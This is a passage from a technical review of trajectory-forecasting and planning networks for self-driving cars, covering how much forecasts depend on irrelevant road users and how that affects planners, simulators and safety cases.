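Deletions based on human labels avoid that mistake, so their small effect is surprising. Abs(Δ) fell by 8%, but the ordinary error fell by almost as much, so the percentage barely changed. A difference of one percentage point is within the variation between training runs that Jost and colleagues later measured for MTR. The standard deviation of the absolute changes fell by 14%, from 0.226 to 0.194 metres, so the largest changes may have shrunk more than the typical ones.

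The effect was probably small partly because few scenes were labelled. The 30,000 labelled scenes were a small addition to the ordinary training set of 487,000, although Roelofs and colleagues made several altered copies of each. Another likely reason is that the training deletions were much milder than those in the test. In a scene with 35 irrelevant agents, RemoveNoncausal removes all of them, but a 10% deletion rate removes only three or four, so the network would still have seen very few nearly empty streets during training.

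Roelofs and colleagues report results for these networks only on RemoveNoncausal, not on RemoveCausal or RemoveNoncausalEqual. RemoveNoncausalEqual would have matched the training better because it deletes only a handful of agents. The lower ordinary error is some evidence that the networks trained with static or non-causal deletions did not simply stop using other agents, since losing useful information should make predictions worse.

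### Restricting attention to likely causes

Ahmadi and colleagues changed the network itself. Their model, CRiTIC, first estimates which agents influence which others, then blocks most of the information from agents estimated to have no influence.

**Separate encoding.** The network encodes each agent's past movement together with the nearby map, without using information from other agents. A later stage can therefore block one agent without changing the encodings of the others.

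A causal discovery network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every ordered pair of agents, estimating whether the first influences the second. During training, the numbers include some randomness, and they can take intermediate values so that the usual training methods can adjust them. At test time, a threshold turns each link on or off. Engineers can change the threshold after training to keep more or fewer links.

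CRiTIC's training adds a sparsity penalty when the probability of a link departs from a fixed low value. Without this penalty, the discovery network could link every agent to every other agent. Because the penalty limits the number of links, training favors links to the agents that most improve the predictions.

Training also includes a denoising task, in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of some agents' encoded movement from the agents linked to them. The idea comes from Granger causality. If the links are right, the past movement of the linked agents should help fill the gaps.

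The links then control attention through a gate:

$$\text{CausalAttn} = (\Phi \odot A)\,V' + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi \odot (J - A)\bigr)\,N .$$

Here $\Phi$ contains the ordinary attention weights, $A$ contains the links, $V'$ contains the information each agent supplies, $N$ is random noise, and $J$ is a matrix of ones. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise.

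Suppose a target gives an attention weight of 0.5 to the car ahead, 0.3 to a parked car and 0.2 to itself, and the parked car has no link to the target. During training, the network receives noise in place of the parked car's information, while the other two contributions stay the same. Attending to the parked car then makes the prediction worse, so training discourages it. At test time $\alpha$ is zero, and the parked car contributes nothing.

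Even with the right links, this gate does not make the prediction fully independent of the parked car. The car supplies no information but still receives 0.3 of the attention. Deleting the car raises the other two weights to about 0.71 and 0.29, which changes the output. The discovery network also combines messages from all agents before it computes the link between any pair, so deleting one agent can alter the links between others. Both effects probably contribute to the remaining sensitivity.

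Ahmadi and colleagues tested two thresholds on networks trained to predict only the AV:

| Network | Links kept | minADE before and after RemoveNoncausal (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | No gate | 0.339 → 0.360 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC | 20% | 0.362 → 0.380 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC | 4% | 0.389 → 0.399 | 0.039 | 9.9% |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 54% "without a significant detriment to prediction accuracy". The 54% is the fall in sensitivity from 21.5% to 9.9%, but the network that achieved it had an ordinary prediction error 15% higher than MTR's. With 20% of the links, the error was 7% higher and sensitivity improved by only about a quarter.

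The claim about accuracy fits the standard WOMD benchmark better, where CRiTIC's minADE on the validation scenes was 0.598 metres, slightly better than MTR's 0.605. But the paper does not say what share of the links this version of CRiTIC kept, so it may have used a different setting from the most stable version.

### Comparing CRiTIC's links with human labels

Labellers marked 13% of agents as causal on average, so a threshold that keeps only 4% of the links can include at most about 30% of those agents, even if every link CRiTIC keeps is correct. For example, if five of 40 other road users are causal, a 4% threshold keeps only one or two road users, while a 20% threshold keeps eight, which is enough to include all five.

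Ahmadi and colleagues used precision and recall to measure how well the links matched the labels. Precision is the share of kept links that labellers judged causal, and recall is the share of causal agents whose links the network kept. Raising the threshold for keeping a link usually increases precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises performance across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.13 because about 13% of agents are causal.

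CRiTIC's ranking scored 0.373, which is almost three times as good as chance but far from the labellers' judgement. Adding the denoising task improved the score slightly, from 0.348, and hardly affected relative sensitivity, which fell from 15.7% to 15.4%.

When Ahmadi and colleagues kept every link at test time, CRiTIC was still more robust than the baselines, so the gate does not explain all of its stability. They suggest that the network had learned to give causal agents more attention weight because it was trained with a restricted set of links. Training with noise could equally have made the network rely less on all other agents, causal or not. Results on RemoveCausal would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only RemoveNoncausal.

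The paper also reports that CRiTIC generalises better to new places than MTR. On INTERACTION, a dataset from 11 locations, CRiTIC's error rose by 0.20 metres from familiar to unfamiliar locations and MTR's rose by 0.28, so CRiTIC's increase was 29% smaller. Much of that difference is due to CRiTIC's worse performance on familiar locations, where its error was 0.19 metres against MTR's 0.14. On unfamiliar locations, its error was only 7% lower (0.39 metres against 0.42), and its error at the end of the path was the same as MTR's.

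Generalising to new places is also a different problem from ignoring irrelevant agents. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a causal model across three datasets, using only the Pittsburgh scenes from one of them for training so that its maps do not overlap with another's. A new city changes the roads, driving habits and mix of traffic at once, and a model could handle all these changes while still reacting to irrelevant parked cars.

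### Varying the "spurious" part inside the network

Pourkeshavarz's CaDeT sorts information into causal and spurious parts without human labels. It computes two sets of attention weights from the same scores:

$$\alpha_C = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \alpha_S = \text{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{q k^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The vectors $q$ and $k$ describe the target and its surroundings, and $d$ is their length. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The minus sign reverses the ranking of the agents. If three agents have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their causal weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and their spurious weights are 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71.

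During training, CaDeT generates 1,000 altered versions of the spurious part by randomly shifting its average and spread. The size of the shifts depends on how much these statistics vary between training scenes, which keeps the altered versions realistic. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \, \text{Var}_i\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{hol}} \mid do(P_S = I_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is the error of a prediction made from the causal part alone. The second is the variance in the error of a prediction made from both parts when altered versions $I_i$ replace the spurious part $P_S$. If three versions give errors of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the variance is about 0.11, and training pushes the network to reduce it. The variance is zero when all the errors are equal. At test time, the network predicts from the causal part only.

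The formula uses the *do* notation for interventions, but CaDeT changes values inside the network rather than road users in the scene. The network also classifies which agents are spurious. A low variance therefore means that the prediction does not depend on whatever the network classified as spurious, even if that classification is wrong. A car braking for the same red light as the target would probably be classified as causal, because it helps predict the target's motion.

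CaDeT has the best published combination of accuracy and stability on the CausalAgents labels. When trained to predict only the AV, it had a minADE of 0.253 metres before the non-causal agents were deleted and 0.254 afterwards. Its Abs(Δ), the average absolute change in minADE per scene, was 0.026 metres, or about 10% of its original error. SceneTransformer was about as accurate, with a minADE of 0.250 metres, but its Abs(Δ) was 0.067 metres.

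The full method slows training modestly. In the supplement, Pourkeshavarz reports that it took 201 milliseconds per training batch, compared with 183 for the same network without it. Most of that increase disappears at test time, when the network no longer needs the altered versions.

It is unclear how much of CaDeT's stability comes from the method. The experiments that switch off one component at a time measure only accuracy, and on a different driving dataset, so the underlying network might already have been stable. CaDeT also has no RemoveCausal result, although its low error on unmodified scenes makes it unlikely that it ignores other agents altogether.

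The result also depends on having plenty of data. When the researchers trained the AV-only version on half the dataset, deleting the non-causal agents raised its average error by 13%, from 0.298 to 0.336 metres, a larger rise than for any of the 2022 networks. The rise accounts for nearly all of the Abs(Δ) of 0.042 metres, so the deletions mostly made predictions worse. Relative sensitivity was still only 14%, so the paper's robustness score hardly reflects the problem.

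Some of the paper's other robustness figures cannot be right as printed. In a test that altered the agents' recorded movements, CaDeT's average error rose by 0.140 metres, from 0.701 to 0.841, but the stated average absolute change is 0.087. The average absolute change cannot be smaller than the change in the average. The deletion results do not contain this contradiction, but it is a reason to repeat them independently.

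### Penalising the amount of information

Jost and colleagues took a more general approach, the conditional information bottleneck. They inserted a small module into existing networks, between the part that encodes the surrounding agents and the part that combines them with the target. The module compresses what the network has encoded about those agents. Its training objective is to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \beta\, I(S; Z \mid H) - I(Z; Y \mid H) .$$

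$S$ is the surrounding agents, $H$ is the target's own history, $Z$ is the compressed description and $Y$ is the target's future path. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes all information that the description retains about the surrounding agents. The second rewards a description that helps to predict the path beyond what can be predicted from the target's history alone.

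Suppose the description holds 3 bits of information, but only 1 bit helps to predict whether the target will stop. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $0.1 \times 3 - 1 = -0.7$. Discarding the two useless bits lowers it to −0.9, so training favours the shorter description. With $\beta = 2$, keeping only the useful bit gives a loss of $2 - 1 = 1$, while discarding everything gives 0, so the network with the lowest loss would ignore all other agents. Jost and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying values from 0.01 to 100.

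Like CaDeT's, this objective does not distinguish causes from correlates. It can only remove information that does not help prediction on the training data.

| Network | minADE without and with the bottleneck (m) | Sensitivity to non-causal agents | Sensitivity to causal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.673 → 0.664 | 12.7% → 11.6% | 61.7% → 58.1% |
| EDA | 0.654 → 0.640 | 17.0% → 14.8% | 72.7% → 65.6% |
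| QEANet | 1.053 → 1.042 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LAformer | 0.948 → 0.985 | Not tested | Not tested |
| BeTop | 0.988 → 1.018 | Not tested | Not tested |

Sensitivity to causal and non-causal agents fell by similar proportions. For MTR, deleting causal agents had 4.9 times the effect of deleting non-causal ones before the change and 5.0 times afterwards. For EDA, the ratio went from 4.3 to 4.4. The networks mainly became less responsive to other agents in general, like the second network in the invented example, but unlike it they also became slightly more accurate, so they had lost little that was useful. MTR's improvement of 1.1 percentage points is smaller than the 1.7-point standard deviation between its original training runs. EDA's improvement is clearer.

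The bottleneck changed the Shapley values for five copies of MTR more favourably. For causal agents that helped all five copies, the average reduction in negative log-likelihood grew from about 0.5 to about 3. For non-causal agents that hurt all five, the increase fell from more than 4 to less than 3.5. But causal agents did not help more often than before, and the signs of the values for non-causal agents still followed the random baseline. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not improve the network's ability to tell causal agents from non-causal ones.

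The bottleneck made LAformer more stable, but the network also benefited less from the surrounding agents. When Jost and colleagues added random noise to the recorded movements, the bottleneck reduced LAformer's sensitivity from 1.06% to 0.35% at the lower noise level, by far the largest improvement in that test. However, including the surrounding agents lowered minADE by only 0.047 metres with the bottleneck, compared with 0.076 metres without it. Measured by negative log-likelihood, LAformer with the bottleneck even predicted better with no surrounding agents (34.0) than with all of them (35.7).

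Jost and colleagues write that the benefit from surrounding agents grew for MTR and EDA. But in uncrowded scenes, where they measured it, EDA's benefit was almost unchanged, at 0.171 metres compared with 0.168, and MTR's shrank from 0.193 to 0.172 metres. The training runs differ too much for either change to mean much.

### Teaching the network how much each agent matters

Rahimi and colleagues used their simulated crowds to train networks to respond more to influential agents than to irrelevant ones, so a network could not succeed by ignoring all agents.

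Their method compares the network's internal description of a full scene, $p_\varnothing$, with its description of the same scene without agent $i$, $p_i$. The distance between them is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{p_\varnothing^{\top} p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing \rVert \, \lVert p_i \rVert} ,$$

which is zero when the two descriptions point in the same direction. Deleting an agent with a large effect on the target should change the description more than deleting one with a small effect. Rahimi and colleagues tried two training losses that encourage this.

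The contrastive loss needs only a yes-or-no label. It increases the distance when the deleted agent is causal and keeps it small when the agent is not. However, it pushes all causal agents equally far away, whether they shift the target's path by 20 centimetres or 2 metres. The ranking loss uses the size of each simulated effect. For two agents with effects $\mathcal{E}_i < \mathcal{E}_j$, it is

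$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} = \max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m) ,$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.001. Suppose agent $i$ moves the target by 0.05 metres and agent $j$ by 0.80, but the distances are 0.020 for $i$ and 0.015 for $j$. The order is wrong, and the loss is 0.006. If training swaps the two distances, the loss falls to zero.

If a network ignores all other agents, all distances are zero and each pair adds 0.001 to the ranking loss. This small penalty still matters because Rahimi and colleagues multiply the ranking loss by 1,000 before adding it to the prediction error. A network that puts the agents in the right order but underestimates all their effects can still have a ranking loss of zero, because the loss does not require the distances to match the sizes of the effects.

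On simulated scenes, the contrastive and ranking losses both made AutoBots estimate the effects of neighbours more accurately, and the ranking loss helped more. It also generally gave the lowest prediction errors in two unfamiliar settings, a crowd of about 30 pedestrians and a narrow street.

To use the method on real data, Rahimi and colleagues trained a network both to predict recorded paths and to rank the agents in simulated scenes, so the recordings need no causal labels. They compared it with AutoBots trained only on recordings, with training on a plain mixture of recorded and simulated scenes, and with training on a mixture in which they also deleted non-causal agents, as Roelofs and colleagues had done. The table gives the average error of a single predicted path, in metres, for professional basketball players and for pedestrians in the ETH-UCY dataset.

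| Training | Basketball | ETH-UCY, a quarter of the recordings | ETH-UCY, all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| Plus simulated scenes | 0.567 | 0.542 | 0.507 |
| Plus simulated scenes with deletions | 0.569 | 0.539 | 0.508 |
| Plus contrastive loss | 0.550 | 0.532 | 0.509 |
| Plus ranking loss | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.494 |

Ranking reduced the error by 3% for basketball and 4% for pedestrians. A network trained with ranking on a quarter of the pedestrian recordings matched one trained on all of them without simulation. Random deletions gave no clear benefit over mixing in the simulated scenes. Since both methods used the same simulated crowds, the improvement from ranking must come from the information about how much each agent matters rather than from the extra scenes.

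The gain may be smaller for networks that predict several paths, and forecasters for WOMD usually predict six. On a third dataset, of people walking around a robot, ranking lowered another network's error by 10% when it predicted one path (from 0.379 to 0.342 metres) but by only 3% when it predicted five (from 0.272 to 0.264 metres).

These improvements are in accuracy. The recordings have no causal labels, so they cannot be used to check whether the networks rely on the right people. Rahimi and colleagues did not test the method on vehicles or on the CausalAgents scenes. In simulation, they found that sizeable causal errors remained, and they doubt that training labels alone will solve the problem in complex scenes. They suggest building more interaction structure into the networks, particularly for influence that passes through a third agent.

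Applying the ranking loss to traffic would require a number for the size of each vehicle's effect, which yes-or-no human labels do not provide. The simulated comparisons that Lusvarghi and colleagues run could produce many such numbers, but they would measure effects on a driving program rather than a human driver.

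## What the dependence means for vehicles on the road

A forecast affects a self-driving car only when a planner acts on it. A wrong forecast may therefore do nothing, make the car brake for no reason, or leave it unprepared for a vehicle about to cross its path. The evidence on how often each happens comes from studies of simulated and recorded drives, none of which attributes a crash on a public road to this fault.

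### From the forecast to the wheels

In a modular system, each program does one job. Perception software locates other road users, and the forecaster predicts where they will go. The planner compares the car's possible paths with those predictions and chooses a path. A safety check may reject that path, and the controller turns the final path into steering, acceleration and braking. The cycle repeats several times a second, so new forecasts keep replacing old ones.

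In a hypothetical junction described by Ahmadi and colleagues, the forecaster wrongly predicts that a car will follow the one in front straight on, when the rear car is about to turn left. If the self-driving car is approaching from the opposite direction, its planner detects no conflict and maintains the car's speed, and the controller follows the plan accurately. The self-driving car is then heading for a collision even though every component after the forecaster is working as designed.

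Once the rear car starts to turn, its movement contradicts the forecast, and the danger depends on how long the wrong forecast lasts. Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) and is 30 metres from the point where the two paths cross.

| Delay before the forecast is right (s) | Distance left (m) | Braking needed to stop in time (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2.4 |
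| 1.0 | 18 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 12.0 |

The first row is ordinary braking, the third is an emergency stop, and the last is harder braking than a normal car can achieve even on a dry road. Deletion tests on WOMD compare one forecast per scene with and without the deleted agents, so they cannot show whether a mistake would last a tenth of a second or two seconds.

The CausalAgents benchmark would probably miss this mistake even if it had labels for the rear car. The front car does influence how fast the rear car drives, so a labeller would mark it as causal and RemoveNoncausal would leave it in the scene. A single yes-or-no label per agent cannot separate this real influence from the forecaster's mistaken use of the front car to predict where the rear car will turn.

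### Missed hazards and needless braking

At the junction, the car misses a hazard because the forecaster does not predict the path that the other driver takes. The forecaster can also make the opposite error and predict a manoeuvre that the other driver does not intend. For example, a row of parked cars might lead it to add a left turn to its predictions for an oncoming car that is going straight. A cautious planner would then brake unnecessarily.

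Needless braking is usually less dangerous than a missed hazard, but a driver following closely may not stop in time. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the fault with a synthetic planner built to brake for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. In the scene with the largest effect, the planner covered 23.0 metres. When the researchers suppressed three irrelevant objects, it covered 35.9 metres in the same time. Because they built these dependences in deliberately, the example does not show how common the fault is.

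Many wrong forecasts do not affect how the car drives because they concern road users far from its path. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) examines which objects matter to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scores a small set of candidate paths. The method removes real objects from the planner's input and adds hypothetical ones to test whether the plan changes. Across 12,146 scenes, the plan depended on about three real objects per scene on average. A bad forecast for one of those objects could change how the car drives.

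### Forecast error and driving quality

Abs(Δ) measures changes in forecast error on recorded scenes. It is a useful guide to safety only if that error is related to how well a car drives, and the evidence for such a relationship is weak.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight forecasters to two planners in a traffic simulator. One planner avoided the predicted positions of other road users. The more sophisticated one, DESPOT, also allowed for uncertainty and for other drivers' reactions. They trained the forecasters on recordings from the same simulator, so unfamiliar roads or traffic could not explain a mismatch between forecasting and driving. They scored each combination of forecaster and planner for safety, speed and comfort.

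Average error on the recordings did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With the DESPOT planner, forecasters with larger errors tended to produce better driving, and the same was true when the researchers used minADE. Forecast error correlated much more strongly with the driving score when they measured it during the simulated drives. The difference between error on the recordings and error in the simulated drives accounted for 77% of the mismatch between error and driving score with the simpler planner and 70% with DESPOT.

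Tran and colleagues attribute this to feedback that is missing from recordings. A forecast changes what the self-driving car does, other drivers respond, and the forecaster then has to predict their responses. Suppose a forecaster wrongly predicts that a car will cut in. The self-driving car slows down, which opens a gap that would not have opened in a recording, and another driver moves into it.

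Computing time also mattered. The table gives driving scores with DESPOT for some of the forecasters. In the real-time test, the simulator did not wait for slow computations. In the slow test, the planner had 30 times as long to compute.

| Forecaster | Uses other agents | Time per forecast (s) | Score in real time | Score in the slow test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
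| LSTM | No | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | Yes | 0.014 | 0.649 | 0.733 |
| LaneGCN | Yes | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| HiVT | Yes | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.753 |

The constant-velocity forecaster assumes that every agent keeps the same speed and direction, so deleting other agents could not change its forecasts. It had the highest score in the real-time test, and none of the networks that used other agents beat it even in the slow test. These networks are older than the best current ones, and the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since each forecaster had only 50 drives per test. DESPOT also models interactions itself, so it may have benefited less from a forecaster that does. Still, the results don't support the idea that a forecaster that scores better on recordings will necessarily make a car drive better.

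The same problem affects planners that learn to drive from recordings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven such systems. In the closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, each system drives 220 short simulated routes and is scored on the distance completed, with penalties for collisions and other infractions. UniAD had the lowest distance error on recordings, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest driving score, 65.89. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Neither is statistically significant, and seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

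NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans on collisions, progress and other qualities, predicted the Bench2Drive ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Their comparison therefore does not establish how much overcaution lowers a planner's score.

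### Planners trained end to end

An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a planned path, and its planner learns from recorded human driving. Some of these systems, such as UniAD, still contain a forecaster. UniAD's planner uses internal features from the learned tracking, mapping and forecasting modules, not just the predicted paths. An irrelevant car could therefore affect the plan even if every forecast looked correct, so engineers could not rule out this fault by checking the forecasts alone.

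The CausalAgents results arguably apply more directly to these planners than to forecasters in modular systems. Models in the benchmark predict the AV's own recorded path, which is very close to what a planner learns to do when it imitates recorded driving. The main differences are that a planner also receives a route instruction and often works from camera images.

Guo and colleagues ran a test similar to deletion on one such planner, SparseDrive. In 81 frames from the nuScenes dataset, they erased the internal features of 4,016 detected agents, one at a time, and measured how far the planned path moved. They counted an agent as relevant if it could physically affect the car, judging by a rule based on its position, speed and type. On average, relevant agents had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as irrelevant ones. In some frames, however, erasing the most influential irrelevant agent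 moved the plan as much as erasing a relevant one.

Even with an average ratio of 9.5, irrelevant agents could still have considerable influence as a group. If 5 of 50 agents were relevant, their influences would total 47.5 units, compared with 45 for the other 45 agents. The combined effect of the irrelevant agents would be smaller than that total unless they all pushed the plan in the same direction. Guo and colleagues reset the planner's memory before each frame, so these results may not match its behaviour during continuous driving.

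When researchers suppressed the irrelevant agents on which the SparseDrive planner relied, the distance between its planned path and the recorded path changed by less than 0.1 metres. They conclude that distance error is unsuited to detecting such reliance. But the planned path had barely moved, so no measure of distance could have changed much. The result is equally consistent with this reliance having little practical effect in most of these frames.

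*CausalVAD* reports closed-loop results for a planner whose training is meant to remove misleading correlations. The next table compares this planner with VAD-tiny, the planner it builds on. The first three rows come from Bench2Drive and the last two from recorded nuScenes drives.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Routes completed without an infraction | 14.18% | 19.42% |
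| Driving score with the car's own speed set to zero in the input | 12.09 | 18.05 |
| Collision rate | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Collision rate with strong noise in the agents' features | 1.87% | 0.38% |

CausalVAD did better than VAD-tiny in every row, but it was not clearly less dependent on its inputs. Setting the speed input to zero reduced VAD-tiny's driving score by 72% and CausalVAD's by 64%. Adding noise to the agents' features multiplied VAD-tiny's collision rate by about 4.3 and CausalVAD's by about 3.5. Much of CausalVAD's advantage under disturbance therefore comes from its better performance without disturbance. The noise affected relevant and irrelevant agents alike, and the experiment deleted neither, so it cannot show which agents the planner relied on.

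*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the route a car would take on an empty road from its adjustments for traffic. One component plans from the map, the route instruction and the car's own motion, and a second adjusts that plan for other road users. The full system scored 91.2 on NAVSIM and 89.5 on the newer version of that benchmark. Wei and colleagues call these results "closed-loop", but NAVSIM replays the other road users' recorded movements whatever the planned car does, so they don't respond to its mistakes.

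When Wei and colleagues tested the first component alone, which ignores traffic, the time-to-collision score fell from the baseline's 94.7 to 70.7. Adding the component that reacts to other agents raised the score to 95.7. A planner can thus be completely insensitive to irrelevant agents and still be unsafe. The full system may also react to irrelevant agents, because its second component receives all of them, and Wei and colleagues did not test it by deleting any.

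Jeon and colleagues ran the closest test in a simulator, but they removed surrounding vehicles at random, without judging which ones mattered. None of these studies deleted only irrelevant road users while a planner was driving, so the effect of such deletions on collisions or needless braking remains unmeasured.

### Learned simulators as a second route

A forecasting fault can also affect driving when a planner is trained in a learned traffic simulator. Such a simulator works much like a forecaster running in a loop. It predicts where every road user will be next, moves them there and predicts again. If the simulated drivers react wrongly, the planner learns to drive in traffic that behaves differently from real traffic.

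In a related test by Schofield and colleagues, the AV repeats its recorded path while a simulator moves all other road users. Over 4,393 scenes in TrafficBots V1.5, the realism score shifted more for causal agents than for the standard set (0.042 against 0.025). The test replays one agent and deletes none, so it measures how simulated traffic responds to a car the simulator does not control, not whether a forecaster's predictions depend on irrelevant road users.

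Increases and decreases may also have partly cancelled out in the two averages, 0.042 and 0.025. The paper's formula averages the size of each change regardless of direction, so it cannot give a negative result, but one of the printed averages, for another simulator, is negative. Measured by minADE, an average position error, causal agents were affected less than the standard set. Schofield and colleagues think the changes mainly concerned interactions, such as collisions and the distance between vehicles, which minADE barely reflects.

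The problem varied between simulators. The next table gives results for the standard set of agents. The last column shows the share of scenes in which replaying the AV's path lowered realism by more than 0.05.

| Simulator | Realism score | Scenes that became clearly less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5, retrained | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
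| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP had a better overall realism score than TrafficBots but failed twice as often when it could not control the AV. SMART was almost unaffected, which Schofield and colleagues attribute to its being trained to predict from recorded movements instead of its own earlier predictions. When they retrained TrafficBots with about one agent in ten following its recorded path, its failures fell by more than half.

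In one failure, a simulated car rear-ended an AV that had stopped at a yellow light. A planner penalized for collisions could learn from such failures that stopping at yellow lights is dangerous. Schofield and colleagues warn that planners trained this way might instead avoid interactions or drive too cautiously. They did not train a planner to see which would happen.

### What non-learned components can catch

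Roelofs and colleagues conclude that current forecasting networks "may not be reliable enough on their own". They advise developers to combine these networks with components that do not learn from data, such as optimisation and traditional robotics algorithms. Researchers have since tested such components both as replacements for the learned planner and as checks on its output.

Simple rules can drive well in simulation. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, learned planners did best on recordings, but a car-following rule scored highest in closed-loop simulation. The comparison favours the rule, however, because the simulated drivers followed a similar rule.

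Look (2026) tests this more directly in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. He kept UniAD's perception and forecasts but replaced its learned planner with each of 16 hand-written ones. In 436 simulated scenarios built from real drives, nine of the hand-written planners scored higher than the learned one and seven scored lower. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

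The best hand-written planner improved most on UniAD's planner when the other car was standing still, hitting it in 13 of 80 scenarios compared with 31 for UniAD's. The hand-written planner normally treats a standing car as an obstacle and finds a way around it, so it needs the car's position but no forecast. The improvement was almost as large with oncoming cars, for which the planner compares the self-driving car's position with the other car's forecast position at each moment. There was no improvement when another car steered directly at the self-driving car.

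A hand-written planner therefore corrects a learned planner that ignores a good forecast, but it cannot detect a wrong forecast. At the junction, it would use the forecast that the rear car is going straight and keep the vehicle's speed unchanged. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best hand-written planner completed the route from the same information. *Look* reasonably attributes those 31 crashes to the learned planner. The other 151 could be due to poor perception, wrong forecasts or weaknesses that both planners share, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

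Checking a learned planner's output also helps, though many collisions remain. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that refines such a planner's output before the car acts on it. Adding the layer to the planner VAD reduced collisions from 117 to 97 over 220 routes, and from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. Removing the layer's geometric test of whether a plan is feasible raised collisions on the first 36 routes from 10 to 17. The car drove almost exactly the same distance with and without the test, so the test was not preventing collisions merely by making the car drive less.

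Which forecasting mistakes a check can catch depends on what it assumes about other drivers:

| Wrong forecast | Possible check | What the check costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| A car turns off the middle of a straight road | Compare the path with the map | Misses real turns into driveways that are not on the map |
| The car ahead keeps its speed, but it brakes | Always leave enough room to stop | Needs a larger gap, which other drivers may fill |
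| An oncoming car goes straight, but it turns | Assume that any oncoming car may turn | Makes the car slow down for many drivers who go straight |
| The car ahead slows down, but it keeps its speed | None, because braking looks safe | Misses the needless braking |

The last row shows a general weakness of safety checks. Most of them detect danger and trigger braking, so they don't reject a plan for being too cautious. Stricter checks can reduce missed hazards but tend to increase needless braking. To reduce both, a developer has to improve the forecasts.

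### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Even if the forecaster responds to some irrelevant road users, the developer could make this argument by showing that the planner and the safety checks keep the resulting errors from causing dangerous driving. A low minADE or a low relative sensitivity would not show this, because both measure only the forecaster.

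To test directly whether the dependence changes how the vehicle drives, a developer could have the complete system drive the same simulated route twice, with and without the irrelevant road users. The developer would count near misses and hard braking separately, since a safety check could reduce one and increase the other. In a reactive simulator, removing a car may also change how other simulated drivers behave, so a change in the vehicle's driving might be a correct response to different traffic. To rule this out, the developer would have to confirm that the road users who matter to the vehicle behave the same way in both runs until the vehicle itself acts differently.

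Showing that failures are rare also takes many drives. If a system completes $n$ independent drives without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, that limit is 1.4%. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one drive in 100,000 would take about 300,000 drives without one. Public benchmarks of a few hundred scenarios can compare planners, but they are too small to show that failures are rare enough for road use.

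Deletion tests on recordings could make this search more efficient. For MultiPath++, removing irrelevant agents changed the error by a metre or more in fewer than 6% of scenes. A developer could use the tests to find those scenes, then rebuild them in a simulator and check whether the complete vehicle brakes or misses a hazard. The developer would also need a random sample of drives to estimate the failure rate on the road, because scenes chosen this way are not representative. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in a simulator where other road users react.

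A regulator who receives only average scores could not tell whether a vehicle has this fault. To judge the risk, the regulator would need the results for the few scenes with large changes, counts of needless braking and collisions, the number of drives used to calculate each failure rate, and evidence that the simulated drivers react as real ones do.
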